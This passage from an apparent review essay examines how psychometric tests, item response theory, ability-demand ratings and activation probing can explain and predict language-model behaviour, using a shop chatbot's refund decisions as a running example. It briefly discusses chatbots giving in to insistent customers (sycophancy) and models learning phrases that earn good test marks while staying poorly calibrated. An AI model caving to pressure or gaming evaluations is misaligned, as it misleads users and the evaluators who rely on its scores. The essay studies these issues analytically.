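It is fairly clear that the engineers should ask about refunds rather than agreeableness, put the questions in a separate conversation, and check the answers against refund decisions for every model they consider. But specific questions help only with behaviour the engineers have already thought of. A broad trait was appealing because it might also help them predict behaviour they hadn't considered.

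### The distance between answers and decisions

Some of these failures could come from a poor match between trait and task, since it is unclear how much agreeableness should affect a moral dilemma. To address this, *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) first tested its tasks on people. Each task was a short scenario aimed at one facet of a Big Five trait, such as sociability or anxiety. Respondents answered with a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points they would allocate, and gave a reason. GPT-5.4 converted each response into a trait score from 1 to 5.

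After three rounds of revision, Yang and colleagues had 11 scenarios in which people's decisions correlated with their self-reports. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness, in samples of 47 or 94 people. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers replaced the scenarios that didn't work. But they still show that the scenarios give people a chance to express the trait.

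The researchers then compared self-reports with decisions in 14 models. Their measure, the knowledge-decision gap, is the average squared difference between the two over the five traits and three runs:

$$G_{KD} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

Here $K_i^{(m)}$ is the self-reported level of trait $i$ in run $m$ and $D_i^{(m)}$ is the level that the decisions imply. People had a gap of 0.445, equivalent to a typical difference of about two thirds of a point. In the Qwen3 family, the gap grew with size:

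| Respondents | Gap | Typical difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.445 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.189 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.234 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.849 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 1.541 | 1.24 |

The smallest model's self-reports and decisions were close together on every trait because both stayed near the middle of the scale, so the small gap does not make it the most self-consistent model. The increase in the gap among the larger models is more interesting, but Yang and colleagues point out that these models also differ in training and reasoning settings. Neuroticism often accounted for much of the gap. GLM-5's self-report and decisions differed by 2.31 points on this trait, enough to add more than 1 to the total gap.

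A large gap doesn't by itself refute premise 3. If every model's self-report were exactly two points calmer than its decisions, the gap for neuroticism would be 4, but the engineers could still predict the decisions perfectly by adding two points. They could not do this with a model that always stays at the midpoint, even though its gap is small. The benchmark is better evidence against taking a score at face value, because a model may look very calm on a questionnaire but make anxious decisions.

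Yang and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having the model, before each decision, state its personality traits, work out which ones the situation involved and plan how to act consistently with them. The gap shrank in 12 of the 13 models for which they had both measurements. This looks like deliberate priming, because the self-description becomes part of the text that leads to the decision. The procedure doesn't make the questionnaire any better at predicting the behaviour of a chatbot that answers a customer's request without these steps.

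## What tests can explain that benchmarks do not

Two chatbots each approve 10% of unjustified refund requests, and the shop's engineers want to know why. Premise 4 holds that a test score can help to answer such questions, whereas a benchmark average only repeats that both chatbots fail one time in ten. But "explain" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence:

| Kind of explanation | Why did the chatbot approve this refund? | What would count against the answer |
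|---|---|---|
| Summary of a pattern | It approves many requests like this one | It refuses most of the others |
| General attribute | It gives in to pressure | It stands firm when users push it on other matters |
| Mechanism | Certain activations raise the probability of agreeing | Removing them makes no difference |

Finding a mechanism requires looking inside the network. Researchers can test the other two kinds of explanation by observing behaviour alone.

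### When "because it is agreeable" explains something

Saying that a chatbot agrees to refunds because it is agreeable is circular if those refunds are the only evidence that it is agreeable. Nothing the chatbot did could then prove the explanation wrong.

The explanation stops being circular when the evidence for the trait comes from other behaviour. If the chatbot also drops correct answers whenever users contradict it, the engineers have reason to expect refunds under pressure before they have seen any. The explanation then also implies what would have happened in other circumstances. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is informative because it implies that a steel cup would have survived the same fall, and "the chatbot paid because it gives in to pressure" implies that it would have refused the same claim from a calmer customer.

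Suppose the engineers vary both the customer's manner and the refund rules, and find these approval rates for unjustified requests:

| Request | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, calm customer | 2% | 2% |
| Simple rules, insistent customer | 2% | 18% |
| Complicated rules, calm customer | 18% | 2% |
| Complicated rules, insistent customer | 18% | 18% |
| Average | 10% | 10% |

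Chatbot A gets confused by complicated rules, and Chatbot B gives in to insistent customers. Their averages are the same, but the engineers could rewrite the rules for A and train B to stick to its decisions. They can also make new predictions, for example that B will back down when a customer insists on the wrong delivery date.

Personality questionnaires have done badly at this kind of explanation, while ability tests have done much better. A general attribute explains behaviour only if it also predicts new cases, and the self-reported traits in the studies by Jung, Contreras and their colleagues mostly failed to do so.

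### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A benchmark average depends on how capable the model is and on how hard the questions are. Item response theory separates the two. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a respondent solves an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the respondent's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply success drops once difficulty exceeds ability. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and researchers usually set its zero at the average ability of the group they tested. For an ability of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, the probability is about 0.82. The same model's chances on other items with that discrimination are:

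| Difficulty | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Ability is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time. If the discrimination were only 0.5, a model with an ability of 1 would have a 0.62 probability of answering correctly at difficulty 0 and 0.38 at difficulty 2, so a right or wrong answer would reveal less about its ability.

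If a benchmark has 80 items of difficulty 0 and 20 of difficulty 2, this model should score 69%. With 20 easy items and 80 hard ones, it should score 31%, although its ability is still 1. The theory also helps to sort failures. A failure at difficulty 3 is expected. A failure at difficulty −1 is rare enough that engineers should look for another cause, such as an ambiguous question or an error in the answer key.

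Researchers estimate abilities and difficulties together, from a table of which respondents solved which questions. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the estimates have meaning only relative to one another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026) points out that all the estimates may change when the group of models changes. A new question has no known difficulty until some models have answered it, so the standard theory can explain results on old questions but cannot predict results on new ones.

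### Equal averages and different abilities

A model can also have several abilities. Take a benchmark in which half the items require reasoning and half require knowledge, all with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge ability | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning items solved | 95% | 50% |
| Knowledge items solved | 50% | 95% |
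| Benchmark average | 73% | 73% |
| Predicted success on a new reasoning task, difficulty 1 | 82% | 18% |

The shop has no reason to prefer either model based on the benchmark average, but the ability profile is a reason to choose Model 1 if the chatbot will have to work out which of several overlapping refund rules applies.

Wang and colleagues propose replacing "task-oriented" evaluation, which averages over a set of tasks, with "construct-oriented" evaluation of the abilities behind those tasks. An average can't explain why a model solves one benchmark item and fails another, because it is the same for every item.

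The proposal depends on finding constructs that work this way in models. José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote it, later worked on two studies that tried to apply it, one on abilities and one on behavioural tendencies. Several other researchers contributed to more than one of these papers, so an independent group still needs to confirm the results.

### Rating questions by what they demand

The study of abilities is the one published in 2026, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had first described in a preprint. They begin with the questions rather than the models, rating each question on 18 scales:

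- Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds.
- Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday life.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is, and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options. The researchers left out some constructs from human psychology, such as working memory and processing speed, because they thought these would reveal little about AI systems.

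Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a written description and three sample questions for every level. In a well-known test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. This question might get level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are meant to be logarithmic, so that a group of $10^l$ people (1,000 people for level 3) has a more than 95% chance of including someone who can solve a question at level $l$.

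GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and settled on consensus ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.70 usually counts as good.

The ratings explain some puzzling benchmark results. One benchmark of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but the questions also place considerable demands on many other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time contain questions so similar in their demands that they can barely separate stronger models from weaker ones. *ADeLe*, a Microsoft summary named after the battery of rated questions, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. Researchers might therefore conclude that models can or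 can't reason depending on which test they use, when the scores differ because the tests make different demands.

### From ratings to an ability profile

Next, Zhou and colleagues gave all the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science. They calculated the share of correct answers at each level of natural science demand and fitted a falling logistic curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level where the curve passes 50%.

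That level was 4.3 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, which solved 62% of about 3,800 questions. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test, its score would fall below 40%, but the model would still solve the same share at each level, so its ability would still be 4.3.

The profiles show patterns that an overall average would hide. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step scored higher on logic and mathematics. The reasoning models also did better on tests of picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters. The last finding is less certain because it rests on only about 300 questions.

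The ability scores depend on some debatable choices. Several models score above 5, although the ratings stop at "5 or more". The researchers extend the curve by adding an imaginary point at level 20, where success is zero, and giving it half the total weight in the fit. The highest scores therefore partly reflect an assumption about questions that nobody has written. Selecting questions on which one demand dominates also doesn't completely isolate that demand, since the other demands may be just as high. The scores also depend on which questions are in the battery, though not on which other models took the test.

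### Predicting success on new questions

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability that the model would answer a question correctly from the question's 19 ratings. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text instead. One was a random forest that used numerical representations of the words, and the other was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for this purpose.

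The measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On questions from familiar tasks, the ratings and the trained Llama both reached 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the word representations. On entirely new tasks, the ratings reached 0.81, Llama 0.79 and the word representations 0.74. On new benchmarks, the ratings still reached 0.75, while the other two predictors got much worse. All these figures are averages weighted toward the stronger models.

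The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. A shop could use such a predictor to pass a request to a human when its chatbot's estimated chance of handling it correctly is too low.

The ratings are evidently useful, but that doesn't show that all the scales are needed. In the supplement to the published version, Zhou and colleagues report how well simpler predictors did:

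| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The 16 for abilities and knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Only unusualness, time needed and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A single rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o produced the single rating in the last row when asked to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this rating alone achieved about four fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing, so most of the predictive power on unfamiliar material comes from knowing how hard a question is in general. A finer scale might have done even better, because a five-point rating can't rank questions that share a value. The detailed ratings add a smaller but useful amount of predictive power and, unlike the single rating, can explain why two equally hard questions have different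 results.

These tests also bypass the ability profiles. The random forest learns directly from the model's earlier successes and failures, and never receives the 18 ability scores. A separate predictor in the supplement does use them. It takes the difference between ability $\theta_i$ and demand $d_i$ on each scale, converts it to a probability $\sigma(\theta_i - d_i)$ with the logistic function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and combines the results with the chance $g$ of guessing correctly:

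$$S = \left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(\theta_i - d_i)^{r} + g^{r}\right]\right)^{1/r}$$

With $r = 1$, this is an ordinary average, in which strong abilities can make up for a weak one. With a smaller $r$, a large shortfall on one scale lowers the result more. The best of the three values tested was 0.25, with an average AUROC of 0.76, only slightly better than the 0.73 for a single difficulty rating on familiar tasks. Part of that advantage may come from $g$. The profile helps predict success, but the evidence for the profile itself is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

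Microsoft's summary gives a higher figure, saying that the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, which applies to familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85. Accuracy and AUROC can differ a lot. GPT-4o solved 71% of the questions, so always predicting success would be correct 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

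GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. It had also rated the questions and could have given high ratings to the ones it found hard, but that can't be the main reason it was so predictable. With ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead, GPT-4o's AUROC was still 0.88 and still the highest.

### Why the model failed

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure and explain it by the second scale, where the question demands 4 and the model has only 2. This explanation isn't circular, because they rate the demand from the question's text and measure the ability on other questions. It also implies that the model would probably succeed if someone rewrote the question to demand only level 1 on that scale.

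Zhou and colleagues call such explanations causal. The predictions are good evidence that demands and success are correlated, but that isn't enough to show causation. In their battery, the demand for forming abstractions correlates at more than 0.8 with two other demands. A question that is hard in one of these respects is usually hard in the others, so it is difficult to tell which shortfall caused a failure. The engineers could find out by writing versions of a refund request that differ in only one demand, as they did with the customer's manner and the refund rules.

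All the questions in the battery come from existing benchmarks, so the additional explanatory power comes entirely from the ratings and the analysis. Developers could therefore learn more from the benchmarks they already use. However, the battery has too few very hard questions even for OpenAI's o1, which solved 84% of the battery. Researchers would need to extend both the questions and the scales to test the much more capable models released since.

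### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

More reasoning ability never makes a reasoning task harder, but more agreeableness can make a chatbot worse at deciding refunds. It approves unjustified requests if it is too agreeable and refuses justified ones if it is not agreeable enough. Psychologists and AI researchers call such tendencies propensities. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, which shares an author with the study of abilities, describes measuring propensities as a promising extension of that study's method, with uses in safety testing.

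Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues developed this extension in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, the options are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too risk-averse takes the first, a reckless one takes the third, and only a model between these extremes takes the second, which is worth the most on average.

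In the standard formula, success keeps rising with $\theta$, so it can't represent this. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiply two logistic curves:

$$P = A\;\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\;\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

The first curve is low when the propensity $\theta$ is too weak, and the second is low when it is too strong. The factor $A$ scales the result so that the probability is 1 halfway between the limits. The researchers also increase $a$ when the limits are close together, so that the probability at each limit stays near 0.5. For limits of −1 and 1 and an initial $a$ of 1, this gives:

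| Propensity | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.07 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

If an item has no upper limit, the second curve is always 1, which leaves the standard formula for abilities. An ability is then a propensity that a model can't have too much of.

The distance between the limits depends on what is at stake. Suppose a model prefers red and has to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with more. If the blue pot contains $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it contains $200, only a strong preference does. A count of wrong choices would mix up the strength of the preference with the difference in money, just as a benchmark average mixes up a model's ability with the difficulty of the questions.

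Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote about 250 three-option questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. GPT-4.1 used written descriptions to set the limits for each question. The questions were deliberately easy because the formula assumes that a model with the right propensity always succeeds.

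Twelve models answered under seven system prompts, ranging from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other, and also without any such prompt. The researchers estimated the propensity that best fitted each set of answers. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the estimate correlated with the requested level at 0.90 or more. For introversion and extraversion, only four of the 12 models reached 0.90, and GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.60. The high correlations show mainly that models follow instructions, as in the experiments by Serapio-García's team. The answers given without such a prompt are more relevant to a model's own tendencies. Meta's Llama 3.2, for example, was close to the reckless end of the scale, at −2.79.

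### What propensities add to prediction

The researchers used 360 questions about short texts to test whether propensities help explain failures. Half of the questions had no answer in the text, and the model should have said that. A model may fail on these questions because it can't tell that the answer is missing, or because it tends to answer anyway. Adding the propensity ratings to the 18 ability and knowledge ratings raised the AUROC by roughly 0.02 on average, from below 0.70.

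A repeat of the comparison covered 12 models and six established benchmarks, none of which was about propensities. On benchmarks the predictor had already seen, the additional ratings changed the AUROC by only 0.0015 (p = 0.38). On benchmarks it hadn't seen, they raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average, and 10 of the 12 models improved (p = 0.007). With that increase, the predictor correctly ranks about 19 more of every 1,000 pairs of one solved and one failed question.

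This gain is small and less certain than the p-value suggests, because the p-value is calculated as if the 12 models were independent, when they belong to four families and all answered the same questions. With only six benchmarks, one or two could account for much of the improvement. The predictor also received ratings of the questions, not the models' estimated propensities, so part of the improvement may have come from a fuller description of each question.

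These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so propensities are hard to detect in them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect a larger effect in long tasks and social situations. Refund conversations would be a better test, since an insistent customer pressures the chatbot to break rules it can follow. So far, the study provides a usable way to separate inability from unwillingness, but only slight evidence that the distinction improves predictions.

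### Tests designed for AI

None of this work involves asking a model to describe itself, and the scales for abilities and propensities were written for AI systems. This is close to what Sühr, Dorner and colleagues recommend in *Position*. They argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems and develop tests specifically for AI. Benchmarks can't replace such tests when people treat the scores as measures of "intelligence" without a theory of what intelligence would be in a machine. Researchers could build the new tests using established psychometric procedures or from scratch.

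For the shop, this would mean defining a construct, such as keeping to the rules under pressure, and writing situations that vary the pressure. The engineers would then check whether the results predict real refund decisions. They would need this check even though the items suit chatbots, because Contreras's questionnaire also suited them and still predicted behaviour poorly.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, propose a much broader programme. They want to replace rankings with a profile they call the "Machine Mindprint", which covers eight areas:

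- calibration (whether stated confidence matches accuracy)
- source integrity
- resistance to suggestion
- stability across contexts
- expressive alignment
- reliable use of tools
- drift over time
- distributional grounding

A "Trust Protocol" would then turn the profile into decisions about where to use the model, with repeated tests to detect changes. The authors, who both work at Evolutionairy AI in Toronto, take no position on whether models are conscious.

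The best argument in "Psychological Test Theory as a Means of Explaining and Controlling AI Models" is that an accuracy score counts every false statement as the same mistake, whether it comes from missing knowledge, misplaced confidence, a failure to keep track of sources or eagerness to help. The paper also argues that fixed tests won't last, because models can learn the phrases that earn good marks. A model may write "I may be wrong" and still be badly calibrated. The paper therefore calls for test situations that change constantly.

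Whether the eight areas explain anything depends on how researchers measure them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin define sycophancy as the tendency to put agreement with the user before the truth "under specifiable conditions". Without those last three words, the definition would only rename the behaviour. Specifying the conditions lets researchers predict when a model will give in and test that prediction. The areas also need to be distinct. A model that accepts a user's false claim could score badly on resistance to suggestion, source integrity and calibration all at once, and the profile would list one weakness under three names. Monitoring drift is something the tester does, so it's doubtful whether it belongs in a list of the model's dispositions.

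### Differences between models and causes within one

Even a well-designed test may explain less than it seems to. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom et al., 2003) argues that a factor which accounts for differences between people need not exist within any one of them. For example, the five factors of personality describe how people differ, but it doesn't follow that five corresponding things inside each person produce their answers.

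The same can happen with chatbots. Suppose two of them handle unjustified refund requests like this:

| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the request | 10% | 30% |
| Apologises when it approves | 20% | 60% |
| Apologises when it refuses | 40% | 80% |
| Apologises overall | 38% | 74% |

Chatbot D approves requests and apologises more often than chatbot C. If many chatbots followed this pattern, factor analysis would find a factor that looks like agreeableness. But within each chatbot the relation is reversed, since both apologise less often when they approve a request. The factor may help explain why D approves more requests than C. Perhaps D's supplier rewarded it for pleasing customers. But the factor doesn't explain why D approved one customer's request and refused the next.

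Factors can also change with the sample of models. Zhou and colleagues mention two analyses of benchmark results, only months apart. One found three factors and the other found a single general factor, most likely, they think, because the analyses used different sets of models. A description of what happens inside GPT-4o shouldn't depend on which other models are in the sample. The same objection applies to the single dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 50 models.

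Borsboom's argument still allows some uses of such factors. A factor that describes differences between models may be enough when the shop compares suppliers and wants to know why one chatbot approves more refunds than another. The engineers need more than that to explain a particular refund or predict how one chatbot will react to a different customer.

The ability profiles avoid this objection because each one comes from a single model's own answers. Psychologists can rarely do this with people, who won't answer 16,000 questions, so they also use data from the rest of the population. Models can answer that many, so this way of explaining individual behaviour suits them better than it suits people. But even these profiles don't identify the process behind the answers. Two models may both have an ability of 4.3 in natural science even though one recalls the facts and the other works them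 out. When the facts are unfamiliar, they may then fail on different questions.

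## Test scores and what probing finds inside the model

If a chatbot approves refunds because it is agreeable, something in its activations should correspond to agreeableness and help to produce the decision. With an open model, the shop's engineers can look for it with probes and steering. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of evidence that a construct from a psychological test has a counterpart inside a model:

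| Evidence | What researchers find | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | A probe predicts the score from the activations | The activations contain information about the construct | Whether the model uses the information |
| Arrangement | Directions for related constructs point in similar ways | The model relates the constructs to one another as people's answers do | Whether this arrangement affects the output |
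| Intervention | Adding a direction changes the answers | The answers can depend on that direction | Whether the model relies on it when nobody intervenes, and whether behaviour outside the test changes too |

Readout is the easiest to achieve. When a customer writes an angry message, a good probe should be able to detect the anger in the chatbot's activations because the message is part of the input, even if the chatbot bases its decision entirely on the date of purchase.

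### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Hsu and colleagues used the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires in Traditional Chinese. The questionnaires had 114 items in 16 subscales and covered empathy, emotions, peace of mind, the Big Five, independence from others, life satisfaction and loneliness. They gave a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it answer the other six as that student would, then repeated this with each questionnaire as the starting point. The 14 models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, half base models and half instruction-tuned.

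Larger models better reproduced the pattern of the 120 correlations between the sixteen subscales. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B, the correlations implied by its answers correlated at 0.81 with those of the students. The model also exaggerated the differences between correlations, with a slope of 1.53, so a difference of 0.20 between two human correlations became about 0.31 in its answers. The smallest models had slopes of around 0.5 and understated the differences.

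Some exaggeration is natural, because random error weakens the correlations between people's answers and a model may leave that error out. Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations for unreliability and still found slopes of 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. This correction treated each questionnaire as a single scale, and when they corrected the 16 subscales separately, the slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92. Several subscales have only two items and very low alphas, which makes the second correction too strong, so it is uncertain whether the models exaggerate the true relationships between the constructs.

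*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) had already shown that models given a person's Big Five answers can reproduce the correlations between people's scores on different questionnaires, and concluded that the models have "genuine psychological reasoning capabilities". A model's answers alone can't show how it arrives at them, so Hsu and colleagues also examined the activations.

### One direction for each subscale

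To find a direction for loneliness, they adapted a method called persona vectors, which contrasts text that expresses a trait with text that doesn't. They gave the model a full set of 114 answers with every loneliness item at the highest rating, and another with every loneliness item at the lowest. All the other answers were random. The model then replied to 20 open questions in Chinese, for example about how it spends a weekend or keeps up a friendship. With ten sets of random answers, this produced 200 replies for each condition. The direction for subscale $k$ is the difference between the average activations:

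$$d_k = \bar{h}_k^{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_k^{\text{low}}$$

The researchers measured how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(d_j, d_k) = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\lVert d_j \rVert \, \lVert d_k \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In people, loneliness correlates with negative emotions, so the directions for these two subscales would have a positive cosine in a human-like arrangement. Across all 120 pairs, the researchers correlated the cosines with the students' correlations. They tested the result with a Mantel test, shuffling the subscale labels 10,000 times.

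| Model | Instruction-tuned, selected layer | Instruction-tuned, layer nearest 60% depth | Base, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.14 or less |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The researchers chose the selected layer after seeing how well each layer matched the human data, which favours high values. The fixed-depth column gives a fairer estimate. All base models, and instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, showed almost no match.

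The study may have mishandled reverse-keyed items. The published procedure sets all of a subscale's items to the highest rating and doesn't mention recoding. If the researchers didn't recode the reverse-keyed items, nine of the 20 items in the "lonely" profile contradict the other 11, and the two items in each Big Five profile contradict each other. That would blur the directions and probably weaken the match with the students.

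### Wording as an explanation

Two subscales might have similar directions only because their items use similar words. Hsu and colleagues tested this with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly the directions ($D$) would match the human data ($H$) if similarity in wording ($S$) were held constant:

$$r_{DH \cdot S} = \frac{r_{DH} - r_{DS}\, r_{HS}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{DS}^2)(1 - r_{HS}^2)}}$$

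The average correlation over the 14 models fell only from 0.115 to 0.113. It would have fallen close to zero if wording explained the match. The average is small because most models had no match to explain, but the correlation didn't fall by more than 0.03 in any model. The result was similar when a separate language model measured how alike the wording was.

Shared vocabulary in the items is therefore an unlikely explanation. However, the control doesn't cover the text the model wrote, which is where the activations came from. Profiles of a lonely person and of a person with many negative emotions may both lead to gloomy descriptions of a weekend. Their directions would then overlap because both reflect gloom, much as sentiment may have linked the three questionnaires in the study by Reuben and colleagues. The model would still need to have learned that lonely people are often unhappy, but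 it wouldn't need a separate representation of loneliness.

The difference between base and instruction-tuned models also has more than one possible explanation. Instruction tuning may reorganise what a model has learned about people, or a base model may not stay in character when it continues a questionnaire, so that its text hardly depends on the profile. Hsu and colleagues therefore say only that their method detected little structure in base models.

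### How a probe can exaggerate

Hsu and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it answered an item from an unseen questionnaire, then trained probes to predict the student's real score from those activations. In the instruction-tuned Llama 8B, 78 of 96 predictions were statistically significant, but the average correlation was 0.29, or about 8% of the variance in the students' scores.

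When the researchers shuffled the activations between students, most of the structure in the predictions disappeared, so the activations contain information about the individual student. Much of that information may simply be the answers in the prompt. A student's life satisfaction helps to predict loneliness, and a regression could learn this from the two sets of answers without a language model. A probe trained on the students' real loneliness scores can learn the same relationship. Researchers would need to compare the probe with a regression on the answers in the prompt to show that the model itself has made the inference.

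Across nine models, the correlations between the probes' predictions had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77 relative to the human correlations, while the models' own answers had slopes of 0.52 to 1.53. The probes' steep slopes do not necessarily mean that small models know more about the links between traits than they express, because noise can also raise the slope. Hsu and colleagues showed this by creating artificial data with exactly the human correlations, hiding them in random activations, and running the same kind of analysis. The true slope was 1, but the analysis gave 1.03 to 1.11 with little noise and 1.39 to 1.56 with a lot of noise.

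The exaggeration comes from ridge regression, the method used to fit these probes, which keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. When the signal is weak, the probe relies heavily on information that several subscales share, and its predictions for them become too similar. Hsu and colleagues estimated how much of each model's slope came from this effect. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 3B, the estimate was 1.48, more than the observed slope of 1.38, so the effect could account for the entire slope. For the instruction-tuned Qwen 14B, the estimate was 1.11 out of an observed 1.77, which leaves 0.66 to attribute to the model. These corrections are rough because the researchers had to estimate the noise from a different analysis.

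### From arrangement to cause

Models with a more human-like arrangement also tended to exaggerate the human correlations more in their answers. These two measures correlated at 0.68 across the 14 models, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.87. The figure was 0.90 among the instruction-tuned models and 0.17 among the base models, though each group has only seven models from two families.

The base version of Qwen 14B gave answers with a slope of 1.28, even though its directions hardly matched the human data. A model can evidently predict one questionnaire from another without the arrangement that this method detects, which contradicts a simple causal explanation of how the two are related.

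Hsu and colleagues also tried steering the instruction-tuned Llama 8B by adding the direction for each subscale to its activations, and recorded how its answers on all 16 subscales changed. The effects resemble the human correlations if, for example, adding "loneliness" raises negative emotions and lowers life satisfaction. The match was 0.28 (p = 0.009) with directions from a regression on the students' scores, but 0.14 and not statistically significant (p = 0.22) with the contrastive directions, which had shown the human-like arrangement. Another run with the same model gave a weaker result, and the effects did not grow steadily with size.

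The researchers call these experiments exploratory and say the results don't establish that the directions affect the answers. They could test this by removing the loneliness direction while the model predicts a lonely student's answers. If the predictions stayed the same, the model would not need that direction for the task.

### The same arrangement in 385 traits

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found a much closer match with a different human reference. They used 77 million ratings that volunteers gave to fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". Two scales are close if the characters who score high on one also score high on the other. The researchers extracted directions for 385 of these scales from the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B. The match with the human ratings was 0.77, or 0.71 without comparisons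 between near-synonyms. Hsu and colleagues had found 0.42 in the same model.

Part of the difference may come from how Geng and colleagues extracted the directions. They had the model play the characters whom people had rated highest and lowest on each scale. If the same villain represents both "cruel" and "cold", the two directions will be similar partly because they share a character. When the researchers left out the characters' names for 220 traits, the match fell from 0.78 to 0.64, so most of it doesn't depend on the choice of characters.

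Two broad dimensions, roughly warmth and competence, accounted for 59% of the differences between the model's directions. Psychologists have found the same two dimensions in how people judge others. They call people's shared ideas about which traits go together an implicit personality theory. Geng and colleagues argue that this structure is latent in language, so a system that learns from text will pick it up. The match is therefore good evidence about the model's knowledge of people, but they add that it doesn't show that the model uses the structure.

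### Directions from 406 fictional characters

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions that represent how strong a trait is, not just whether it is present. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 characters, including Tony Soprano from *The Sopranos* and Lady Mary Crawley from *Downton Abbey*. For every item, the model gave a rating and a short explanation in character. They turned the ratings into trait scores and the explanations into descriptions of the character.

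The researchers then put the descriptions into new prompts with ten everyday questions and recorded the activations. They averaged the activations of characters with the same score and fitted a regression for each trait and layer:

$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

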